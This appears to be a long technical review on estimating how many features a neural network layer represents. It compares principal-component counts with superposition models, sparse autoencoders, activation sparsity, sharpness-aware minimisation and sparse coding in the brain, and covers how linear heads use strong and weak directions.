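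The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, so each of them averages 1/d. The product of two different coordinates averages zero, because it is as often positive as negative. Each term $w_i w_i^\top$ therefore averages to the identity matrix divided by d, and the sum is

$$C \approx s^2\,\frac{M}{d}\,I.$$

Every direction carries about the same variance, so the spectrum is nearly flat and k90 is about 0.9d. The number of features affects only the spectrum's overall scale. We can't infer the number from that scale, because the scale also depends on the size of the feature values, and doubling them all would quadruple it.

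The approximation improves as the number of features M grows. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the eigenvalues lie between $(1-\sqrt{d/M})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/M})^2$ times their average. For 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, the range is 0.81 to 1.21 times the average. The participation ratio is about dM/(d + M), the same formula as for finite samples, but with the number of features in place of the number of inputs.

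| Features in a layer of width 100 | k90 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100, perpendicular | 90 | 100 |
| 100, random directions | 51 | 50 |
| 1,000, random directions | 83 | 91 |
| 10,000, random directions | 88 | 99 |
| 1,000,000, random directions | 90 | 100 |

So 100 perpendicular features and a million overlapping ones give the same k90. Randomness matters only when M is close to d, where chance overlaps leave some directions nearly empty. If a network spreads its features out to keep interference low, the spectrum gets flatter. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical result that, for M unit vectors in d dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least M(M − d)/d, and they reach that minimum only when $WW^\top$ is (M/d) times the identity. Equally variable features packed to minimise total squared overlap therefore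 have a perfectly flat spectrum. The overlaps can also be small, though with 10,000 features in 100 dimensions the largest cosine between two directions has to be at least about 0.1.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such packings in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which made the idea popular. Their network takes M feature values f, squeezes them through a layer of width d < M, and tries to rebuild them. The encoder computes h = Wf, and the decoder computes

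$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b),$$

where b is a vector of biases. Training minimises the squared error, in some experiments weighted by how important each feature is.

Without the ReLU, the best solution is PCA. As *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) summarises, such a linear network represents at most d features, keeping the most important ones and discarding the rest, so counting its principal components would count the features it represents. With the ReLU and sparse features (zero on most inputs), the trained network stores more than d features, and the number grows as the features get sparser. When all features are equally important and equally sparse, their directions form regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra.

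Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder reads the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It makes a mistake only when both features are active, because they cancel and h is 0. For p = 0.01, this decoder explains 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear decoder explains half of it, however rare the features are. The layer has one principal component, but two features can be read from it.

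Three features fit into a plane in the same way, at angles of 120°. If only one is active, the ReLU removes the interference and recovery is exact. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that input from one with no active features.

Shi and colleagues also give a formula for the share of a dimension that each feature occupies:

$$c_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

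The shares add up to at most the rank of W. Five features arranged as a pentagon each get 2/5 of a dimension, which makes 2 in total. The rank, and with it the component count, thus limits the sum of the shares and leaves the number of features open. (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that this measure can give a score of 1 to a feature that is nearly absent. Its formula has $\|w_i\|^2$ in the numerator. With the fourth power, the feature in its example scores about 2 × 10⁻¹².)

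In these small models, the absolute size of the eigenvalues does indicate how many features there are. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) shows that features interfere only when they lie in the same eigenspace, the set of directions that share an eigenvalue. If all features have unit length and unit variance, two opposite features in one dimension give an eigenvalue of 2, and five features arranged as a pentagon give 2.5 in each of their two dimensions, so each eigenvalue equals the number of features per dimension. But nobody knows the scale of the features in a large trained network, and k90 doesn't depend on the absolute size of the eigenvalues.

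*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can store a number of features exponential in its width and still let linear probes recover them, provided that only a few are active on any input. According to Shi and colleagues, if at most *a* of the M features are active at once, a width of order $a^2 \log M$ is enough for a single linear map to recover them. A width of about $a \log(M/a)$ is enough for a decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that explains h.

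### Features that share a component, and features that need two

Superposition can hide features even when the count is high, and correlation between features can hide them by making the count low. Suppose a layer has ten features with perpendicular directions, each with variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The covariance matrix then has one eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1 and nine of 0.1. The first component explains 91% of the variance, so k90 is 1, although all ten features can be read separately.

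Real features are heavily correlated. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on Wikipedia text, using the presence of each of 10,000 common words as a feature, so the true features are known. Their decoder has the same form as Elhage's. In the standard toy models, overlap between features is noise that the ReLU has to remove. In this autoencoder, some of the overlap helps. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so storing them in similar directions lets each help reconstruct the other.

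In a smaller experiment, they trained autoencoders of different widths on the same twelve features, whose correlations form a cycle, like those between neighbouring months. Up to a width of five, the network with a ReLU placed the features on the circle that PCA finds. At widths of six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at twelve it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

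The circular solution needs smaller weights than filtering out interference does. Filtering takes feature directions of about unit length, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features, whereas for a projection onto the top d components they add up to only d. Consistent with this, Prieto and colleagues found that clusters of related words were clear in a narrow autoencoder of width 200, faded at 800, and returned at 800 when they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Since language models usually train with weight decay, their leading components may well each combine many related features.

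A single feature can also need more than one component. The days of the week are cyclic, so a network could place them evenly around a circle, which PCA counts as two components. According to Shi and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found such circles for days and months in GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B, copying only the circular part of the representation from one input to another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. The evidence for GPT-2-small is weaker. Its circles are clean, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, and nobody ran the causal test on it.

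Researchers dispute whether such a circle is one feature. Prieto and colleagues get a similar circle of months by compressing twelve separate one-dimensional features, because PCA on the raw word counts for the months already gives a circle. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) cites several studies in which data without any oscillation had oscillating principal components. A circle in a PCA plot is therefore not proof of a circular feature. Depending on the interpretation, the two components hold one feature, two (the circle's coordinates) or twelve.

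The number of features also depends on how the researcher describes them. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use the example of a small language model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 62% to 75% accuracy at telling black pieces from white ones, and 99% at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The activations, and so the component count, are the same for both tasks, but only the second description yields features with linear directions. They conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature.

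### Variance and use

A linear head can compensate for a direction's small scale with larger weights, so it can read a weak direction almost as well as a strong one unless noise or a penalty on large weights prevents it. A network can therefore depend on a feature that contributes very little to the variance.

Lampinen and colleagues measured how large this gap can be in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained a small network to output two independent yes-or-no features of a string of zeros and ones, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs, and its last layer computes both from the same representation in the same way. In a later discussion, *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues report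 that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that representation and the hard one about 5%. A 90% threshold may discard up to 10% of the variance, twice the hard feature's share. When the task included several easy features, these occupied the leading components, and with four of them the hard feature was barely visible in a PCA plot.

They traced the gap to two causes. First, networks tend to learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier end up with more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Second, a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another. A wide layer may use many of these at once, which spreads the feature's variance thinly over many directions, so one hard feature can add nothing to k90 and several components to k99. The bias also appeared in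 transformers and convolutional networks, and it generally persisted under different optimisers, dropout and weight decay.

Lampinen and colleagues note that their own term, "bias", may be the wrong word for the representation, because the differences in variance reflect real differences in how the network computes the two features. Even if it is, an analysis that ranks directions by variance would draw attention to only some of the features the network uses.

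The count can also change while the features stay the same. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) describes a simulation in which a network with 1,024 hidden units receives just two underlying quantities in scrambled form. After training with weight decay, the top two components held 99.57% of the variance, so k90 and k99 were both 2. In a network with random weights, the top two held about 25%, and the spectrum fell off smoothly over hundreds of components. A linear probe recovered the two quantities almost perfectly from either network. Training without weight decay gave an intermediate result, with the two quantities explaining 78% of the variance in the representation, compared with 99% with weight decay. A low count here reflects how the network was trained at least as much as the number of quantities a probe can find.

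The experiments above compare variance with what a head can read. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested how a network's behaviour changes when only the strongest directions remain. They trained two-layer transformers of width 32 to predict the right closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. In a transformer, each position computes a *query*, which the network compares with the *keys* of other positions to determine where to take information from. Friedman and colleagues computed singular vectors from the keys and queries of 1,000 training sequences and projected all keys and queries onto the top few.

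With only four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences with bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably. The gap also appeared on deeper nesting. Character-level models of Java code showed similar gaps on deeper nesting and on other programming languages, mainly for predictions that depend on exact rules. Directions with little variance on familiar inputs can therefore be necessary on unfamiliar ones, and a count computed on familiar data leaves them out.

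This result concerns the keys and queries of one attention layer, not a whole representation, and most of the evidence comes from tiny networks. *From Neurons to Neutrons* gives evidence on the other side. Its networks kept most of their performance when they made predictions from a subset of their principal components, and the paper argues that performance should have collapsed if the components were meaningless. The two findings are compatible, because Friedman and colleagues also found a close match on familiar inputs. Later work has mostly extended the warnings. For example, Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2024 study that observed similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

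The massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied in language models are the extreme case of variance without matching content.

### Counting features by other means

The leading alternative to principal components for counting features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which can contain many more directions than the layer has units. Researchers call the dictionary entries *latents* and hope that each corresponds to one feature.

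Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use such a dictionary to count features. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs, divide by the total for all latents, and apply the entropy rank formula to the resulting shares. The result, F, is the effective number of features. The ratio of F to the number of units, d, measures superposition, and a value above 1 means that the layer holds more effective features than it has units. They explain that eigenvalues could not show this, because a covariance matrix of d units has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so no count based on the spectrum can exceed d.

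They tested the method on 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into 5 units. They could compute F from the weights of these models without a sparse autoencoder, and the estimates made with an autoencoder correlated with those reference values at 0.94. No component count could exceed 5 in any of the models.

In the small language model Pythia-70M, whose layers are 512 units wide, 21,000 latents were active in one early layer. Bereska and colleagues put the effective number at 5,600 in their text, but a figure caption gives 10,000 for what seems to be the same layer. Both estimates are far above 512, but they differ by almost a factor of two, so the absolute number is not very reliable.

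The method can also return a small number. Bereska and colleagues applied it to transformers that perform simple algorithms and found about 12 effective features for reversing a sequence and 10 for sorting one. When they reduced the reversal network from its original 45 dimensions, it kept working until it had about as many dimensions as features. With fewer dimensions, its performance collapsed and it did not use superposition. They suggest this is because its features are active on nearly every input. In a network like this, a component count and a feature count could agree.

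The main weakness of the approach is that F depends on the dictionary's size and the strength of the sparsity penalty, both of which the researcher chooses. On a task with known structure, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty it kept rising, because the autoencoder split single features into finer and finer pieces. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not treating F as a literal count of features.

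Shi and colleagues collect further reasons to doubt that a dictionary's size matches the number of features. In one study, the data were a mixture of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the true number of features was two. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents still scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. A component count would also have been far too high. Unless the clouds were very far apart, k90 would be near 90, because round clouds spread equally in all directions. In GPT-2 small, at least ten latents shared a single yes-or-no property. Dictionaries that are too small merge correlated features. In one test on synthetic data with 3,200 known directions, an autoencoder explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the directions.

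One comparison with PCA comes from a study of a model of single cells. Of the 82,525 latents in the model's dictionary, 99.8% did not show up among the leading singular vectors, and the study took this as evidence of superposition. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a layer has at most as many singular vectors as units. Most latents in a dictionary much wider than the layer will therefore nearly always match none of them, whatever the network does. In the same study, only 3 of the 48 tested transcription factors (proteins that control genes) produced the specific responses that the latents should have predicted. A study of a forecasting network gives a counterexample to widespread superposition. Enlarging the dictionary changed the network's performance by 0.2% on average, and the study concluded that the network did not need superposition.

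Shi and colleagues don't think activations alone can settle whether a layer holds more features than dimensions. The answer also depends on the chosen list of features, error tolerance and type of decoder. They also think "how many features does a model have?" is the wrong question unless it specifies whether it means features the layer can store, features a decoder can read at the same time, or features the network can compute with.

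### What a component count can establish

Projecting a centred representation onto its top k principal components gives the smallest squared error of any linear reconstruction from k numbers. That error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. A k90 of 50 therefore means that a linear reconstruction needs at least 50 numbers to keep 90% of the variance. A nonlinear reconstruction might need fewer, for example one instead of two for points on a circle.

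This makes the count useful for choosing between theories that predict different numbers of dimensions. For example, *Transformers learn factored representations* trained a four-layer transformer of width 120 on sequences generated jointly by five independent hidden processes. Each token combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data marked the separate parts. To predict well, the network must track the state of every process, which takes two numbers per process. Tracking the processes separately takes 10 dimensions, while tracking all combinations of their states jointly gives a representation that spans 242 dimensions and has a k95 of 135.

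k95 was about 100 before training, then fell and settled at 11, which rules out the joint version. A count of 11 is not enough to infer that there are five processes, since eleven one-dimensional features would give the same result. To find that out, the researchers varied one process at a time while holding the other four fixed, and counted the dimensions each one used. The five counts added up to 14, compared with 12 for all five processes together, so the five sets of directions were almost perpendicular.

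In the same experiment, the count also changed while the number of processes stayed at five. The researchers replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones, which makes the best predictions depend on correlations between the processes. k95 still dropped to about 10 early in training, but then rose again as the network learned those correlations, and it rose further with more noise.

The count can also serve as a lower bound on the number of features. If a representation is a constant plus a weighted sum of M fixed directions, its covariance matrix has rank at most M, so the component count cannot exceed M at any threshold. The bound fails if the representation contains curved features or noise, which can fill every dimension. The middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B has a k90 of 2,051 in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. If that layer were perfectly linear and free of noise, it would hold at least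 2,051 features, and it could hold millions.

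## How is sparsity related to the count?

Sparsity and low dimensionality are different properties. A layer can be as sparse as possible and still have nearly full rank, and a layer with no zeros can have rank 1. Both properties suggest that a network uses only part of its capacity, and researchers sometimes treat them as the same thing. For example, *The Inductive Bottleneck* (2025), a study of vision transformers, uses "representational sparsity" to mean a low entropy rank.

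"Sparsity" also has several meanings. In *sparse firing*, each input activates only a few units, which can differ between inputs. *Dead units* output zero on every input. Features can also be sparse, meaning that each occurs in few inputs, whether or not it has its own unit.

Activation sparsity, the share of activations that are zero, mixes these together. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, compute it over all units and inputs of a layer at once, and again for each channel separately. The figure for the whole layer hardly limits the rank. In each of these three invented layers of 1,000 units, 90% of the activations are zero:

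| Layer | Rank | k90 |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit is active on its own random 10% of inputs | 1,000 | 900 |
| 900 units are dead, and 100 are always active and vary independently | 100 | 90 |
| All units switch on together, with the same value, on 10% of inputs | 1 | 1 |

The extreme case of sparse firing is a one-hot code, in which each input switches on exactly one of d units. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* gives it as the extreme example in neuroscience, under the name "local code". Suppose the active unit has the value 1 and all units are equally common. Each unit then has variance (1/d)(1 − 1/d). Any two units have covariance −1/d², because they are never on together. The covariance matrix is

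$$C = \frac{1}{d} I - \frac{1}{d^2}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. The activations always add up to 1, so there is no variance along $\mathbf{1}$, and every direction perpendicular to it has variance 1/d. With 1,000 units, 99.9% of the activations are zero, but there are 999 equal eigenvalues and k90 is 900.

Dead units limit the rank because a unit that never changes has no variance. A layer of 1,000 units with 600 dead ones cannot have a rank above 400.

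### Rare features

Making features rarer doesn't change the rank, but it can make the count depend almost entirely on the threshold. Suppose a layer represents 10 common features, each with variance 1, and 1,000 rare ones, each of which equals 1 on 0.1% of inputs and 0 otherwise. The features are independent, and their directions are perpendicular unit vectors.

Each rare feature has variance 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999. Together the rare features contribute 0.999, which brings the total variance to 10.999. The 10 common features explain 90.9% of it, so k90 is 10. Reaching 95% takes a variance of 10.449, and the remaining 0.449 requires 450 rare features, so k95 is 460. By the same calculation, k99 is 900. A linear head could read any of the layer's 1,010 features perfectly.

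Small changes in how often the rare features occur move the count a long way:

| Share of inputs containing each rare feature | k90 | k95 | k99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10 | 10 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 460 | 900 |
| 0.2% | 409 | 710 | 950 |

Two collections of text could therefore give k90 values of 10 and 409 for the same network if one has twice as many rare features per page as the other. The participation ratio is steadier, at 12.1 for the middle row, but only because the rare features barely affect it.

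k90 is low because some features are much more common than others. Without the 10 common features, the other 1,000 would have equal variances and a k90 of 900, however rare they were. The count also depends on sample size. Among 1,000 random inputs, about 368 of the 1,000 rare features would never occur, so no measure could count them.

If every feature in this example had its own unit, a typical input would activate about one of the 1,000 rare units. The layer would fire sparsely and have a low k90, but have no dead units. (In a narrower layer, the same rarity is what makes superposition possible.)

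### Sharpness-aware minimisation

In one well-documented case, units die and the count falls when a network is trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss at the current weights. SAM first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, and it often improves accuracy on new data. Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, found that SAM also lowers the rank of representations, which they define as k99.

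Their clearest case is a network with three inputs, one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and one output, trained on 20 examples to imitate a fixed network with three hidden units. For this experiment only, they raised the variance threshold to 99.99% to separate the results for different values of ρ more clearly. Ordinary training gave a rank of 19, the highest that 20 centred examples allow, and SAM gave a rank of 4. The rank fell as whole units became inactive. At the largest ρ, only 10 of the 100 units were active on any training example. The other 90 were inactive on those 20 examples, but a new input could still activate some of them.

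Andriushchenko and colleagues also explain why the units die. To a first approximation, a SAM step is an ordinary step on the loss plus ρ times the length of the loss gradient. That length grows with the hidden activations, so part of every step pushes them down. For hidden unit j with incoming weights $w_j$, one step on input x includes the change

$$\Delta\langle w_j, x\rangle = -\,\eta\,\rho\,\frac{\sqrt{\ell}}{\|\nabla f\|}\,\sigma(\langle w_j, x\rangle)\,\|x\|^2.$$

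Here η is the step size, ℓ is the loss on this example, ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, and σ is the ReLU. The change is zero for a unit that is off and negative for one that is on. The change is largest early in training, when the loss is high. Once a unit is off for every training example, it receives no gradient and stays off. The overall size of the weights increased with ρ, whereas weight decay would have reduced it.

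Larger networks showed the drop in rank too, though not always the dead units. For an image classifier of the ResNet-18 type, Andriushchenko and colleagues measured k99 at the third of four blocks. They avoided the last block because its rank falls to about the number of classes with or without SAM. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the rank fell steadily as ρ increased, whereas the test error was U-shaped. The figures for one variant of SAM on CIFAR-10 are typical:

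| ρ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.29% | 6.53% | 6.38% | 7.12% | 10.64% |
| k99 | 5,048 | 4,801 | 4,699 | 4,578 | 4,383 |

The network with the lowest rank made the most errors. Lower rank goes with better accuracy in the first three columns but with worse accuracy in the last three. The CIFAR counts come from 10,240 training images, so counts this large are probably underestimates. The networks ranked in the same order at thresholds of 95%, 99% and 99.9%.

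They also compared published networks trained on ImageNet with and without SAM. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and Mixer-B/16 is a related design that replaces attention with fully connected layers.

| Where measured | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, SAM | Mixer-B/16, ordinary | Mixer-B/16, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After half the blocks | 412 | 346 | 425 | 369 |
| After three quarters | 467 | 426 | 301 | 477 |
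| Last block | 680 | 617 | 695 | 620 |

Across five such models and three depths, SAM lowered the count in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception is the Mixer after three quarters of its blocks, where SAM raised the count from 301 to 477. The ordinary Mixer's 301 may be the anomaly, because its count drops from 425 to 301 and then more than doubles with depth, while the SAM version's count rises smoothly.

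Dead units explain only part of the fall in rank in deep networks. In a ResNet-18 with post-ReLU activations, 77% of the units in the last block were active under SAM at ρ = 0.6, compared with 100% after ordinary training, but the curves for rank and active units did not match exactly. In a vision transformer trained to match photographs with captions, the number of active units inside the blocks did not fall. Most of the drop in rank there came from the attention layers, each of which raises the rank, but by less when ρ is larger. The rank of the text representation fell even when the text network was frozen and SAM trained only a single linear layer on top of it.

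### Forcing the rank down

SAM lowers the rank and also improves accuracy, so the lower rank might cause the improvement. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They trained an image network and a text network to match photographs with captions in both directions. To lower the rank without SAM, they replaced the last weight matrix of each network with a product of two matrices with a small inner dimension, which the rank of the output cannot exceed.

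The bottleneck lowered the error in one retrieval direction from 23.3% to 22.7% and raised it in the other from 22.2% to 22.9%. SAM lowered the two errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that low rank is a useful side effect of SAM, for example for compressing stored representations. The test covers one dataset and restricts only the last layer, so we can't tell from it whether a lower rank in earlier layers would help. It shows that lowering the count at the input to a linear head is not enough to improve accuracy.

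There is a similar negative result for sparsity, although it comes from a comparison, not an intervention. Potgieter and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training. On CIFAR-10, the normalised networks reached 86.0% accuracy on unseen images and the others 79.4%. The two groups differed consistently in sparsity, but Potgieter and colleagues judge that this was not a significant factor in generalisation. Earlier work they cite on fully connected networks found that batch normalisation made representations less sparse and usually improved accuracy on new data.

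### Sparse codes and dimension in the brain

Neuroscientists have a theory of why sparse firing should *raise* dimensionality. It came from studying the cerebellum, a brain region important for movement. In the cat cerebellum, an estimated 7,000 input fibres connect to about 200,000 granule cells, and a single Purkinje cell receives the granule cells' output through adjustable weights, as a linear head does. In the classical theory, which goes back to Marr and Albus, the granule cells turn a low-dimensional input into a high-dimensional representation, and a high firing threshold, which makes firing sparse, helps them do so.

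A small example shows how the threshold does this. Suppose the inputs are points on a circle, and many units have preferred angles spread evenly around it. Each unit's output is the cosine of the difference between the input's angle and the unit's preferred angle, minus a threshold, or zero if the result is negative.

| Share of units active on each input | k90 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
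| All (no threshold and no ReLU) | 2 | 2 |
| Half (threshold 0) | 3 | 2.7 |
| One tenth (threshold 0.95) | 15 | 15.8 |

Without a threshold, every unit is a linear function of the point's two coordinates, so the rank is 2. With a high threshold, each unit responds only to a short arc, and separate arcs need separate directions. The intrinsic dimension is 1 in all three rows.

The high threshold limits generalisation. When a tenth of the units are active, two inputs more than 36° apart activate entirely different units. A linear head can give them unrelated answers, which makes it good at discrimination, but whatever it learns from one does not carry over to the other. With half the units active, any two inputs share some units unless they are exactly opposite, so a head generalises more readily but learns fine distinctions less easily.

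In 2013, Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi described this trade-off between discrimination and generalisation, using a model in which randomly connected neurons combine several sources of information. The share of active neurons controlled the balance, and the best share was close to 10% in the realistic cases they analysed. *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Reduces the Dimensionality of Sparsely Coded Representations* found a similar optimum of 10% to 15% in a model of memory.

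The fly's odour memory seems to use a similar compromise. A fly has about 2,000 Kenyon cells, which are analogous to granule cells, and 5% to 10% of them respond to an odour. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* explains that a one-hot code would be a poor choice because it could store no more than 2,000 odours, and the fly would miss an odour whenever its one cell failed to respond. Such a code would also not help the fly recognise slightly different mixtures as the same smell.

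*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* relates the trade-off between discriminability and generalisability to dimension. Neurons that respond to random nonlinear combinations of colour and shape produce a high-dimensional representation with high discriminability and low generalisability. Neurons that respond only to what the task requires produce a low-dimensional representation that generalises well but has low discriminability.

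Later work suggests that sparsity and dimension are each limited guides to how well a linear readout performs. Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, modelled the cerebellar circuit with a linear readout fitted by least squares, and varied the share of active cells by changing the threshold. The readout was best at sorting random patterns into two categories when less than 10% of the cells were active, regardless of the number of patterns, the noise or the number of input variables. For learning a smoothly varying output, as in motor control, the best share was much higher, and it rose with the smoothness of the function. The difference was largest with few training examples.

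Sparser firing raised the dimension of the granule layer in this model, and for smooth tasks the higher-dimensional representation did worse. Xie and colleagues conclude that dimension alone can't explain performance across tasks. Performance depends on whether the functions that the representation makes easy to learn resemble the one the task requires.

In two other models, dimensionality also did not track performance. In the memory model whose optimal activity level was initially 10% to 15%, continually replacing neurons with new ones improved performance at every activity level, lowered the optimal level to 4% or 5%, and reduced the dimensionality. In a model of the fly, *Compensatory variability in network parameters enhances memory performance* found that replacing a small group of the most selective Kenyon cells with useless ones removed one network's advantage over another, but the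 changes in dimensionality did not follow the changes in performance.

### Measuring both in the same network

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted active units and principal components in agents that play Atari games. Each agent has convolutional layers followed by two layers of 64 units. The table covers six agents trained on Pong with the same recipe. In half of them, the convolutional layers kept their random starting weights and only the later layers learned. The participation ratio describes the second 64-unit layer, and k95 apparently does too.

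| Convolutional layers | Active units, first layer | Active units, second layer | k95 | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5 | 54 | 17 | 9.6 |
| Frozen | 7 | 46 | 23 | 11.7 |
| Frozen | 11 | 57 | 26 | 13.7 |
| Trained | 64 | 64 | 49 | 29.1 |
| Trained | 64 | 64 | 27 | 11.4 |
| Trained | 64 | 64 | 32 | 12.6 |

The three trained agents all use every unit, yet their participation ratios range from 11 to 29. In the frozen agents, a handful of active units feeds a layer with a k95 of 17 or more, because the ReLU maps the few incoming signals into new directions. Norton counts a unit as active if its mean activation is above 0.01, which would miss units that encode rare features, such as those in the earlier example, whose mean is 0.001. In these agents, however, the units below this threshold were unimportant. Silencing the active units in the first layer reduced the score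 to that of random play in every Pong agent, while the active units were enough on their own.

In the game Breakout, agents with frozen layers had 17 to 25 active units and a participation ratio of 10 to 14. Trained agents had more active units (51) but a lower ratio (3.6). These figures may not show an inverse relationship within a single layer, because the active units appear to be those of the first layer, while the participation ratios describe the second.

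Exact zeros are rare in large language models because most current designs don't use the ReLU. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* therefore creates them by keeping the largest entries of each activation vector until they make up a chosen share of its total absolute value, and setting the rest to zero. *Critical sparsity* is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy. In the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, larger models generally tolerated more zeros. In Gemma and Llama, larger models also had a lower entropy rank relative to layer width, which the researchers take as a sign of greater redundancy.

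Part of that fall may come from finite-sample bias, which is stronger in the wider layers of larger models. The two measures also diverge within models. The feed-forward layers of these models multiply one vector by another, called the gate. The gates had about the same relative rank as the products but tolerated fewer zeros. The researchers suggest that effective rank may not fully capture how well a model withstands sparsification.

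Another recent result uses the name "effective rank" for a quantity that has nothing to do with principal components. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that the last layer's representation of the final token gets sparser as questions get harder. The pattern held for harder mathematics problems, for multiple-choice questions with 15 or 20 options instead of 10, for texts that contradict what the model has learned, and for longer texts. Their main measure is the share of a vector's squared length that lies in its largest 5% or 10% of coordinates. They also report an "effective rank", which they define for a single vector h as

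$$\frac{1}{d}\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2}.$$

This measure applies the entropy rank formula to shares computed from one input's coordinates, not from the variances of many inputs along their principal components. A one-hot code gets the lowest possible score, 1/d, on every input, while the entropy rank of its spectrum is d − 1. The finding that harder inputs lower this number is evidence about sparse firing, but it doesn't show whether a set of hard questions has a lower k90 than a set of easy ones.

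Some of the reported values can't come from this formula. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Jin and colleagues report an average effective rank of 0.67 for inputs whose largest 5% of coordinates hold, on average, 57% of the squared length. Under the stated definition, the average effective rank could not exceed about 0.5 for these inputs. The published figure may be the entropy divided by its maximum, ln d. That ratio would still fall as a vector becomes more concentrated.

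## When should a linear head do better with fewer dimensions, and when with more?

If there are more training examples than dimensions and no penalty on the weights, a linear regressor makes the same predictions whether its input has a component count of 1 or 900. Put the n training representations in the rows of a matrix H and the n targets in a vector y. Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on these examples, and its prediction for a new representation h is

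$$\hat y(h) = h^\top (H^\top H)^{-1} H^\top y.$$

Now apply an invertible linear change to the representation, which turns $h^\top$ into $h^\top A$ and H into HA. The new prediction is

$$h^\top A\,(A^\top H^\top H A)^{-1} A^\top H^\top y = h^\top A A^{-1} (H^\top H)^{-1} (A^\top)^{-1} A^\top H^\top y = \hat y(h).$$

An invertible linear map of the features leaves the head's predictions unchanged, because the new weights undo the map exactly. But the map can change k90, the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. A layer of 1,000 uncorrelated units with variance 1 has a k90 of 900. Multiplying one unit by 100 raises its variance to 10,000, which is 90.9% of the total, so k90 drops to 1. The head divides that unit's weight by 100 and makes the same predictions. Whitening raises k90 to about 0.9d in any d-dimensional layer whose covariance eigenvalues are all above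 zero.

The count can matter only if the head treats strong and weak directions differently. A penalty on large weights causes this, because a direction with a tenth of the spread needs a weight ten times as large to have the same effect on the output. Early stopping has a similar effect, because each step of gradient descent from zero weights multiplies the remaining error in the weight along component i by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$, where η is the step size and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along that component. After ten steps with η = 0.5, the weight along a component with variance 1 has covered 99.9% of the distance to its final value, while the weight along one with variance 0.01 has covered 5%.

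The spectrum also matters when there are fewer training examples than dimensions. Infinitely many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent from zero converges to the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) gives this well-known fact as the reason most theory studies that solution. Which vector is smallest depends on how the directions are scaled, and so on the spectrum.

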